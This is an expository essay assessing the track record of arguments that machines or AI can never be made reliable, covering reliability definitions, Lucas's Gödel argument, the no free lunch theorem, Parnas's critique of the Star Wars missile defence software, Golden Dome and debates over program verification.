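# The track record of in-principle arguments that AI can never be made reliable

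## What does it mean to say that a machine can never be reliable?

Engineers, philosophers and mathematicians have argued for decades that machines will never be able to do certain tasks. Many of these arguments concern reliability, meaning whether people could ever depend on software, or on artificial intelligence (AI), to run a missile defence, find a hidden flaw in another program or answer a question truthfully. An in-principle argument is an argument that no amount of effort or progress could achieve something. It differs from the more common complaint that the thing is hard or that nobody has done it yet, which can go out of date within a year. Later progress can't overturn a sound in-principle argument, so anyone who accepts one has a reason to stop trying.

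The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave an early example in 1959, when he argued from a theorem of logic that no machine can match a human mathematician. In the 1980s, software engineers argued that nobody could ever trust the programs of a planned American missile shield. More recently, computer scientists have argued that language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next, must always make some things up. Enough time has passed to check many such arguments against events, but doing so requires some agreement on what "reliable" means and what each argument predicted.

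### Reliability, with a lift as the example

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an international standard's definition of reliability, under which an item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure", for a set period and under set conditions. In other words, reliability is how often a system does what its job requires in that period and under those conditions.

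Suppose the controller of an office lift, the small program that shuts the doors and moves the car, stops the car between floors once in 10,000 trips. That is a failure rate, the number of failures per hour, mile, task or question, and engineers express it in several ways. Course notes from Central Connecticut State University distinguish the probability of failure on demand, here 0.0001 per trip, from the rate at which failures occur over time. If the lift makes 500 trips a day, that rate is 0.05 failures a day, and its reciprocal, the mean time to failure, is 20 days. These figures all describe the same lift, although one failure in 10,000 trips sounds more reliable than one every 20 days.

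An owner can estimate the lift's failure rate by running it and counting the failures. But testing covers only a sample of trips, and a lift with this fault would get through 1,000 test trips without a failure about nine times in ten. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do, such as "the car never moves unless the doors are closed". The proof covers every possible sequence of button presses, including those that no tester thought of, but only for the property in the specification, so proving that the car never moves with its doors open does not show that it goes to the right floor.

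Reliability in this sense is broader than freedom from faults. *ISO 25010*, an international standard for software quality, divides it into four parts: faultlessness, availability (a lift is running when people need it), fault tolerance (it works despite a dead sensor) and recoverability (it returns to service after a breakdown). A lift with a failed door sensor has a fault, but it can still go to the nearest floor and open its doors so that nobody is trapped.

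AI systems need more care on the same points. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The definition can raise or lower the failure rate. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by unsound reasoning, and they count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and either declines to answer or refers the question to a person. A lift controller can run unchanged for twenty years, but evidence about an AI system goes out of date quickly because a change to the model, its instructions or its tools may invalidate earlier tests.

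### Three claims that people confuse

"It will never be reliable" can mean that a machine will never be free of error, that it will never be good enough for a given job, or that we will never be able to know that it is good enough.

The claim that a machine will never be free of error is usually true but often unimportant. It is true of lifts, for example, as it was of the attendants who used to operate them.

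Nobody can assess the claim that a machine will never be good enough until someone names the job and sets a threshold, and thresholds differ enormously. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. They observe that it may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable on its own. US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No theorem supplies such numbers, and NIST leaves the precise thresholds to human judgement.

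The claim that nobody will ever know whether a machine is reliable is about the evidence, not the machine. A controller could be perfect from its first day and its owner could still have no way to show it.

Arguments often begin with one of these claims and end with another. For example, someone shows that a large program will contain errors and concludes that it will not do its job, or shows that tests cannot establish a very low failure rate and concludes that the rate must be high. Both conclusions need a further premise.

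A machine with high average accuracy can still be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two sets. They scored the consistency of results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, since in both cases the user knows what to expect. Three successes out of five score only 0.04. Their overall reliability score also included other qualities, such as whether a model coped with a reworded instruction and whether its stated confidence matched its results. Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially but the overall score rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and almost none on more open-ended ones. Breaches of explicit rules did become much rarer. These results are good evidence that models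 can become much more accurate without becoming much more reliable, but weak evidence that they can never be reliable, since they show only a slow trend in particular models.

### "Never wrong" and "better than people"

Suppose that human attendants used to stop the lift badly once in 2,000 trips, and that a controller does so once in 10,000, or once every 20 days. The controller met the standard "better than the people who do the job now" on its first day, but it may never meet the standard "never wrong". A single mistake therefore shows that the machine is unreliable only under the stricter standard. Applying the other standard also requires measuring how often people fail at the same task in the same conditions, which critics and enthusiasts both tend to forget.

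Human performance can be too low or too high a standard for a machine. It can be too low when machines fail together. Each attendant makes his own mistakes, but every copy of a controller may make the same mistake on the same input. Engineers call these correlated failures, and they make a second opinion less reassuring. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents that shared a model tended to fail together, so multiplying the figures for individual agents would not give the reliability of the group. The standard can also be too high, since a coding assistant that is worse than its user may still be worth having if the user checks what it writes.

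### The anatomy of an in-principle argument

Most in-principle arguments combine a theorem or an observation with a linking premise, which authors often leave unstated, to reach a conclusion about real machines. In the case of the lift, the observation might be that nobody can test every possible sequence of button presses, and the conclusion might be that nobody can ever trust the lift. The linking premise is then that only a complete test could justify trust. Anyone who accepts a proof, a long service record or a mechanical brake as grounds for trust will reject that premise.

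Philosophers of physics have examined the same structure in "no-go theorems", results that seem to rule out a whole kind of theory. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that Bell's inequalities, which limit how far certain theories can reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics, are not no-go theorems by themselves. He adds that some such results are striking in a debate about the foundations of physics but have no force when the question is what engineers could build to imitate quantum statistics.

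People may also be free to drop a premise. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) gives the example of a forest service that wants a democratic way to combine its members' preferences. Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, shows that no procedure meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The service can still relax a condition or change its goal a little, and such work has opened up new methods. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch wrote in 1989 that most developers keep trying after a proof that they cannot succeed, not necessarily out of obstinacy but because they have some flexibility in their goals. The blogger uvdn7 reproduces the passage in *What good are impossibility results*.

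Impossibility results are still useful. Lynch's first point was that they help people know when to stop trying. The law of conservation of energy, for example, predicts that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. The premise linking the law to any such machine is that the machine is a physical object, which is hard to deny.

Arguments about AI range between these extremes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues explicitly that nobody can solve a problem that requires the answer to an unsolvable sub-problem, and that controlling AI requires the answers to several of these. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on whether control really requires those answers. The theorems concern the sub-problems in their full generality, and a working method of control might need only some cases, or only an approximate answer. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy list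 more than forty results and find that certain theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that restrict their use. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as proved without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions". They conclude that the purely deductive results rule out guarantees of 100%, which supports the claim that a machine will never be free of error but leaves open whether one could be good enough.

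### How to judge an old argument

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sets out a method for assessing such arguments. The assessor extracts a falsifiable prediction from the argument, then makes its hidden assumptions explicit. The original author may disown the extracted prediction. The assessor should find the most reasonable version that events could refute, without overstating the claims of an argument they dislike or understating those of one they favour.

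Their example of extraction is the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns learners, meaning methods that generalise from labelled examples to new ones. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible way of labelling the examples is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on examples they have not seen, which for yes-or-no questions is 50%. For example, if the sky has been blue every day so far and each of the next ten days could be blue or green, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences, and exactly 512 of them match whatever a learner predicts for tomorrow. The past record makes no difference, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes the odd consequence that a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is as likely as not to be green tomorrow.

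Bruce Edmonds built on these results to show that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues asked what anyone would observe if this were true, and found that it puts almost no constraint on the future. It allows for a program that does better than any human being in every situation a human being would ever meet, so it does not rule out general AI, even though it seems to at first.

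The no free lunch theorem is correct, but it describes a world without patterns. Applying it to real machines requires the premise that our world resembles a random draw from all possible worlds. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested that premise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Random data almost never do. The chance that a random string has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is below one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues found that real data sets were highly compressible, and they could reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels in standard image collections were drawn uniformly at random. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures,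 and networks designed for vision still learned from them.

Lucas's argument illustrates the search for hidden assumptions. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas reasoned that a machine is such a system, that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and that no machine can therefore equal a human mind. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this puts no limit on what a machine can actually do. The most they could extract from the argument was a weaker prediction, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. They also found that the argument assumes a real program on a real computer behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything provable in its system, and not like a person, who misses things, contradicts himself and carries on.

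Alan Turing had questioned that assumption before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 talk, excerpted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he accepted that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but added that the theorems have no bearing on a machine that does not claim to be infallible. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, and he asked that machines be given the same allowance. The physicist Roger Penrose later replied that human error is irrelevant because mathematicians have access to truths that exist independently of them. Even if that reply saves a thesis about minds, it does not identify a task at which a fallible machine must do worse than a fallible person.

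### Four verdicts

Once an argument has yielded a prediction, its record falls under one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stands | The prediction held | The case arose, people made serious attempts, and the predicted failure persisted; or a proof applies to real machines and its linking premise survives scrutiny |
| Stands in a narrower form | Only a weaker version held | A clear statement of the weaker version, and a case that broke the stronger one |
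| Overtaken | Events refuted it | A real machine that did what the argument ruled out, by the standard that the argument set |
| Untested | The case that would test it has not arisen | A description of the missing case |

The no free lunch argument is right in the narrow sense that no learner does best on every conceivable problem. But one family of networks, the transformer, now handles language and vision tasks that used to need separate designs. This contradicts the stronger lesson many practitioners drew, that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. Lucas's prediction is too vague to judge until someone names the task at which self-reference should cause trouble.

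One working machine refutes a claim of "never", whereas failed attempts, however many, only add support, so a verdict that an argument "stands" holds only as of its date. If nobody built the system, neither side has been proved right. Whether a working machine refutes an argument also depends on which of the three claims the argument made. A machine that works well for years refutes the claim that it would never be good enough, but not the claim that nobody could have known beforehand that it would be.

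Hindsight distorts all such grading, so Armstrong and colleagues judge a prediction by its wording at the time and ignore its author's later clarifications. This rule matters for the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 attack on AI they found remarkably prescient but too extreme in its conclusions. Grades also depend on who assigns them. Armstrong and colleagues divided the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers to grade. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true". A review that Kurzweil commissioned had put his score at 102 out of 108.

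## Was it true that the "Star Wars" missile defence software could never be trusted?

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics nicknamed the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "Star Wars" because it planned to put sensors and weapons in orbit to shoot down Soviet missiles. Computers would have to run the battle, so the programme's managers set up a panel on computing. One member, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned in June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. He argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) that nobody could ever trust the software.

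He did not oppose weapons research. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and he wrote that his objections were specific to this project.

### What the software had to do

A Soviet missile would climb under power for a few minutes and then release about ten warheads, and probably decoys, each on a slightly different path. These would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and fall through the atmosphere in as little as 40 seconds. In that time the software would have to detect the launches, calculate the paths and likely targets, tell warheads from decoys, choose a weapon for each shot and check whether the shot had worked. The timetable comes from the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the panel that Parnas had left.

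Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, gives the scale as thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. A 1983 government study estimated that the program would need 10 million lines of code, and some later estimates exceeded 40 million.

### The argument from untestability

Parnas began by explaining why software surprises the people who write it. Engineers describe a bridge or an amplifier with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, so they can infer from a few measurements what happens in between. Programs lack this property, and one changed digit can send a program down an entirely different path. Early digital devices had so few states (distinct internal conditions) that their makers could test them all. Computer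 hardware has many more states, but it consists largely of copies of the same small circuits, which engineers can test one at a time. Software has even more states and very little repetition. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

Even trivial programs have too many cases to test. *SDI* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, cites the computer scientist John Shore's calculation for a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. Testing every possible sum at one a second would take about 1.3 billion years. A machine that ran a billion tests a second would finish in about 16 months, but with two more digits on each number it would take 10,000 times longer.

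Most large programs have this problem and people use them anyway, so Parnas listed what was different about SDI. Software that aims weapons contains assumptions about the targets, such as how a warhead moves and how it looks to a sensor. The Soviet Union could change some of those characteristics on the day of battle. It would also attack the shield, so nobody could predict which computers, sensors and links would still be working. Parnas had seen programs survive the loss of some of their parts only under four conditions, none of which SDI met: past experience showed which parts were likely to fail, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

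He also knew how military software becomes reliable in practice. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to change programs at sea, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software had to be tested on the ground and then in the air, under conditions close to battle, and errors still turned up in combat. But nobody could stage a nuclear attack to test missile defence software, and a real attack would be over in an hour or so, too soon for repairs. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

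The claim that the software could never be trusted is about what people could know, so it could be true even of a shield that worked. It rests on the observation that nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before the one occasion when it matters, and on the premise that only such tests, followed by repairs, could justify confidence (some people now argue in much the same way about the first critical attempt to align a very powerful AI). Parnas sometimes went further and wrote that such systems could not be built at all. His evidence supports that claim less well, since the lack of a test does not show that a system would fail.

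### Simulation, telephones and loose coordination

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to found the field of AI, gave an early reply in *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), a file of notes and drafts. He objected that no law of computer science stops people from making a program reliable without testing it in war. Many programs already contained parts for emergencies too dangerous to stage. Programmers could test such programs in simulated conditions harsher than the real ones, and could use computers to prove parts of the programs correct. He added that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack, and that the attacker's decoys would also depend on software that was hard to debug.

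In a draft letter a few days later, McCarthy (1985) cited the program that ran AT&T's electronic telephone exchanges as a precedent. It had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and he wrote that it had worked well from the moment AT&T switched it on.

McCarthy was right that no theorem in computer science rules out SDI, and Parnas had not cited one. But McCarthy's remedies needed information that nobody had. A simulated attack is only as good as its author's guess about the real one, and McCarthy's notes describe the computing requirements as "completely unknown". He meant this as a criticism of opponents who quoted program sizes, but it is an equally strong objection to a simulation written in 1985.

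An AT&T executive told the Senate that the telephone network was the most relevant model for SDI. Engineers who designed and maintained the company's exchanges disagreed. They wrote to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests, and that new software arrived with about one error in every thousand lines. The Office of Technology Assessment, which quotes both, listed features of large systems that people have come to trust and asked which of those features SDI would have. Its examples of trusted systems included Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s that protected a small area.

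| Reason for trust | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have used it heavily in real conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers can foresee the conditions it will meet | Yes | No | No |
| A breakdown does little harm | Yes | No | No |
| Its task changes little during development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its designers can learn from similar earlier systems | Yes | Yes | No |

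When a telephone exchange fails, the company reroutes the calls and repairs the program. It also knows roughly how many calls to expect, and its customers are not trying to destroy the exchange.

Parnas's former colleagues on the panel, the Eastport Study Group, made a better reply because they attacked the premise that a system must be tested as a whole to be trusted. They agreed that nobody could test a full shield short of war, but pointed out that people trusted the American nuclear arsenal, which nobody could test as a whole either. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assume that about 80% would do so in a war, because one missile's fault does not normally cause another's. The panel wanted faults in the shield to be independent in the same way, so it favoured many local groups of sensors and weapons that could each fight with little help from the rest. Engineers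 could then test a few groups and infer how the whole shield would perform.

The panel estimated that tight coordination, which for example stops two weapons from firing at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20%. It considered that gain worth giving up for a system that people could test. It also criticised the contractors for designing the weapons first and treating the software as something to add later. It concluded that, with a better design, the software could be built with technology "that could be developed within the next several years".

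The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the panel had not released the analysis behind the 20% figure, and that when groups exchange less information, each needs more complicated software. Copies of a program also tend to fail in the same situations, so a decoy that fools one group of sensors may fool them all. Testing one group would reveal this only if the testers happened to use the right decoy. Offensive missiles also have an advantage because their targets mostly stay in place.

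The two sides also disagreed about what the defence had to achieve. Adams reports that Parnas took Reagan's words literally, whereas Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, regarded any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment. The programme's managers told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had never aimed for a leakproof shield. They thought it would be enough if Soviet planners could not count on a successful attack. A defence that might stop half the warheads could meet this much lower standard. Parnas's problem would remain, however, because anyone relying on that figure would still need evidence for it.

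Twenty years after the essays, *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* (Halpern, 2005) blamed customers for unreliable software. Mark Halpern, a programmer of nearly fifty years' experience, thought that his $200 copy of Microsoft Word would have cost nearer $2,000 if Microsoft had removed its errors before selling it, and that he probably would not have paid that much, but that a government that feared for the nation's survival would pay for reliable software. He added that software never wears out and always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. He conceded that a fully realistic test was impossible but thought it unnecessary, since a defence needs only a good enough chance of success to deter a rational enemy.

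Halpern is right that money can buy better software than the kind sold in shops. But consistency helps little when the input is new, because a program that mistakes a new decoy for a warhead will do so every time. More money also wouldn't tell the programmers about weapons that the enemy has not yet revealed. Halpern was also defending a different system, meant to stop a few missiles from "rogue states", perhaps without decoys, and Parnas's premises are weaker for that system.

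### The verdict of 1988

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the software was feasible. The office's advisers included Parnas and a member of the Eastport panel. It also reported the view of Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on large software projects, who had told a Senate hearing that existing methods were good enough to build the system.

The agency defined a catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10% or less of what the designers expected, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. For example, a shield designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The agency found "a significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the shield would fail this way in its first battle. It didn't expect foreseeable advances in software engineering to help much, and it thought the software might not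 even pass the more realistic peacetime tests.

One of its examples shows how precautions against computer faults can introduce new ones. The space shuttle carried four computers that ran the same program and voted on critical calculations, with a fifth running a different program as a backup. On an early launch attempt, a fault in this arrangement kept the backup from synchronising with the other four, and NASA had to postpone the flight 20 minutes before lift-off.

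The SDI managers replied that adequate testing would be possible, and that the armed forces had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defences without complete tests. The agency's finding was more careful than either side's rhetoric. The agency accepted Parnas's view that doubts about the shield's dependability might never go away, but left open whether a government could reasonably rely on it despite them. It did not predict that the shield would fail, and it gave no probability of failure because it had no sound way to calculate one.

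### What happened instead

Parnas's central claim, that nobody could have justified confidence in a full defence against a massive nuclear attack, is untested because the United States never built the shield. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, before any of the planned weapons were in orbit, and the US government ended the programme under that name in 1993. Even deploying the shield might not have tested the claim, because, as the Office of Technology Assessment observed, if the shield had deterred an attack, nobody would have learned whether it worked.

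Smaller missile defences do have a record, and part of it closely fits Parnas's account. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery that should have intercepted it did not fire. The US General Accounting Office found that a small rounding error in the software's timekeeping had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running, until the clock was off by a third of a second. The radar therefore looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its true position. The designers had not expected anyone to run a battery for so long. Israeli forces had reported the problem two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

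Parnas expected this kind of error to appear only in battle, and the Army fixed it the way he described, by changing the program in the field. The war lasted long enough for a repair, which a nuclear exchange would not. But one fault in one battery is little evidence of Patriot's overall reliability, which is still disputed. Estimates of how many Scuds it stopped range from most of those it engaged to almost none, so even combat does not always show how well a defence works.

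The United States also keeps 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its territory from a small attack. They hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests between 1999 and 2023 and have never been used in combat. At least twice, an interceptor failed because the part that should hit the target did not separate from its rocket, which is not a software problem. Firing several interceptors at each missile improves the odds. If each has a 57% chance of hitting and they fail independently, four of them have a 97% chance of at least one hit. But if all four share a flaw that the incoming missile exposes, firing the other three does not improve the odds. The Eastport panel's argument for inferring how the whole system would perform from its parts depends on the same assumption of independence.

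Israel's defences have been used in combat far more often. Its Iron Dome system has shot down thousands of short-range rockets since 2011. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, and the Israeli military said its defences, with American help, stopped more than 80% of those they tried to intercept. The missiles that got through killed about 30 people.

These results refute a cruder argument, once popular among opponents of missile defence, that trying to "hit a bullet with a bullet" is hopeless. They do not refute Parnas's argument, because Israel's systems lack most of the features on his list. Israel has used them in combat many times, and its engineers can study each attack and change the software before the next one. The enemy's missiles are mostly of known types. Failure also does much less damage when the warheads are conventional, whereas a shield that stopped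 85% of 10,000 nuclear warheads would still let 1,500 through.

The landing of NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars in 2012 is a better counterexample to the linking premise. Nobody could rehearse the full sequence on Earth, including the rocket-powered crane that lowered the rover to the ground, and it worked the first time. Tests of the parts, simulations and a sound knowledge of physics had given its engineers good reason for some confidence, so a complete rehearsal is not always necessary. But no opponent was trying to defeat the landing, and the engineers knew in advance what the gravity would be. Parnas's argument is strongest where the designers face an intelligent opponent and can't write down in advance what the system will meet.

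### Golden Dome

In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced a new national missile shield, Golden Dome, which would again include interceptors in space. It is the closest thing to a second test of Parnas's argument, though its aims appear narrower than Reagan's. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against strikes on the country's leadership and attacks by rogue actors.

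The programme's supporters regard testing as a central problem. In *For Golden Dome to work*, Sarah Mineiro, a former staff director of a congressional subcommittee on strategic forces, recalled the loss of a $327 million Mars spacecraft in 1999. One piece of ground software had used imperial units and another metric, and investigators blamed a lack of rigorous end-to-end testing. Mineiro wanted the whole chain from sensor to interceptor tested, with real targets as well as simulations, before the first deployment, planned for 2028.

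The first large-scale tests of Golden Dome concentrated on the command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). In November 2026 the programme's deputy director argued that a stopgap federal budget was not slowing progress (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). Military leaders also want AI to help run the battle, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Using AI could save time in a short war, but it would give the testers another component to understand.

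Engineers have much better tools than they had in 1985. They can run thousands of simulated battles and send new software to a ship at sea, as the Navy did for its Aegis system in 2024. But Schmidt and Guertin, who both once ran the Pentagon's office for operational testing, argue that simulation still cannot fully replace live trials and that no test fully anticipates a clever opponent. Their paper, *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), covers American weapons in general.

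Schmidt and Guertin's main example is the simulator for the F-35 fighter. Its developers underestimated the task and had to abandon their first design. The second succeeded, and Schmidt and Guertin call it a gold standard, but it came into use only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft. The developers could check their simulator against real flights, whereas nobody can check a simulated nuclear attack against a real one. The Pentagon has also sharply cut its independent testing office at a time when it can field new software faster than it can test it.

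We could justifiably trust Golden Dome against one or a few missiles of a known type, because tests can approximate that case reasonably well. A massive attack with unfamiliar decoys is as hard to rehearse as it was in 1985, and nothing in the programme so far justifies confidence that the system would work against one.

### Three predictions that are easier to check

Parnas also considered the technologies that might have rescued SDI, and he made predictions about several of them. (He rejected mathematical proofs of programs as well, which raises separate issues.)

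Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect "the next 20 years of research to change that fact". Those 20 years ended in 2005, but nobody seriously tried to build the full shield, so his prediction is untested as he worded it. His reasons are easier to judge, and they still hold. He argued that better methods would reduce errors without eliminating them, and that engineers would still need field tests and experience with similar systems. Halpern thought in 2005 that methods for nearly error-free software had existed for decades, but he too relied on exhaustive testing. In 2026 Schmidt and Guertin were still asking for realistic trials.

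Parnas distinguished two meanings of AI. The first is any use of computers to solve problems that once needed human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind but found no special technique in it that SDI could borrow. The second is a method in which programmers write experts' rules of thumb into a program and add a rule whenever a case goes wrong. He considered this dangerous, because the rules were inconsistent and incomplete and "one never knows when the program will fail". He also asked where SDI would find its experts, since nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

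Modern AI systems learn from data instead of following rules that programmers copy from experts, so Parnas's criticism of that method does not strictly apply to them. They need examples of decoys rather than an expert on them, but an enemy would keep its best decoys secret. His complaint about unpredictable failure still applies. Rabanser and colleagues found that the accuracy of recent models rose much faster than their reliability. Parnas also expected little help from AI in building reliable software, but AI tools now write code, generate test cases from requirements and look for flaws that human testers might miss. His prediction still holds in a narrower form, which is that using AI does not by itself produce a system whose failures people can foresee.

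The third prediction concerned automatic programming, in which a person describes what a program should do and a computer writes it. Parnas had heard such promises throughout his career. In the 1940s the phrase referred to a machine that punched paper tape, and later to the translation of languages such as Fortran into machine instructions. He concluded that it had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one people already had. If the description spelled out the steps, writing it was still programming. If it gave only the desired result, the computer would usually produce a hopelessly inefficient program. He expected no drastic improvement in reliability unless people could work from descriptions that gave only the result, and he doubted that these would be practical for systems with tight deadlines.

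AI now writes much of the world's new code, often from a few sentences of plain English that describe the result but not the steps. Programmers no longer do the part of the work that Parnas thought would remain, so the prediction that automatic programming would change little is out of date. His definition of automatic programming could still fit if English counts as the next higher-level language.

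AI's effect on software reliability is less clear. Schmidt and Guertin ask who makes sure that a change suggested by a language model is secure and reliable, and they expect human testers to need new methods for checking such code. Parnas also observed that people make mistakes in descriptions just as they do in programs, and that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy description for SDI. However quickly an AI system can write battle-management code, it still needs information about what an enemy's decoys will look like.

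## Can a program be proved correct?

Nobody could test the "Star Wars" software in realistic conditions, but a mathematical proof might have made the test unnecessary. To prove that a lift never moves with its doors open, an engineer first shows that the rule holds when the controller switches on, because the motor is off, and then that no instruction in the program can break the rule if it held just before. The rule therefore holds after any number of instructions, whatever buttons people press. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for this kind of reasoning in 1969, and many of his colleagues hoped that programmers would one day prove all important software correct.

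Parnas doubted that proofs of correctness would help with SDI's software. In 1985 he wrote that the proved programs he had seen were well under 500 lines long, whereas SDI might have needed 10 million. He added that even if he had a proof of that software, he would not know what it meant, because nobody could state precisely what the software had to do. His objection about size is now out of date, but advances in proof methods have not removed his objection about requirements.

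### Proofs that nobody would read

The dispute had begun six years earlier, when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof alone gives little reason to believe a theorem. Mathematicians come to believe it after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, found simpler versions and used the result elsewhere. Without that process, errors survive. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found its fatal flaw for eleven years. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group produced proofs of contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's.

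Proofs about programs don't get the scrutiny that mathematical proofs do, because they are long and shallow. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof and wrote that "Nobody is ever going to read it." They also doubted that engineers could assemble a large proof from small, readable ones. More than half the code in a real system handles screens, error messages and the like. Requirements can be complicated, as with the French railways' payroll, which had more than 3,000 rates of pay, and they may change daily. A proof for one version of a program may not hold after a single line changes.

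Two of their predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. They asserted the "basic impossibility" of verifying any system large and flexible enough for a real task, and they thought fully automatic verification was impossible. Even if somebody built an automatic verifier, they expected it to reject every real program, because anything so complex contains mistakes.

A computer can check a proof that nobody reads, so a dull proof isn't worthless just because people won't read it. Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules, and a checking program rejects the proof if any step fails. People then need to trust the checker, which is small enough to examine closely. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

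De Millo and colleagues had already objected that some simple statements have formal proofs too long for any computer to write down. This is true in the worst cases, but an engineer only needs a proof for the program at hand, and can rewrite a program that is hard to prove correct. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise observed that such proofs rarely required much ingenuity, and that a program was suspicious if its proof did. He expected automatic checkers to help.

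### The program on paper and the machine on the desk

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. His 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract things. A program on paper is abstract, but a running computer is a physical machine, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when someone runs it.

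Ten researchers answered in a joint letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the journal for printing it. They argued that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee, and that Fetzer had overlooked existing work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare had promised such a guarantee, and he compared the ten to religious zealots. He also denied having called proof useless, and said he objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program would perform.

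Hoare had been more careful than Fetzer suggested. In the disputed sentence, Hoare wrote that people could in principle discover all the consequences of running a program by reasoning from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley, in a letter that Barwise printed in 1990, pointed out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment" when he quoted the sentence. With those words restored, Hoare's claim depends on a description of the machine, which could be wrong.

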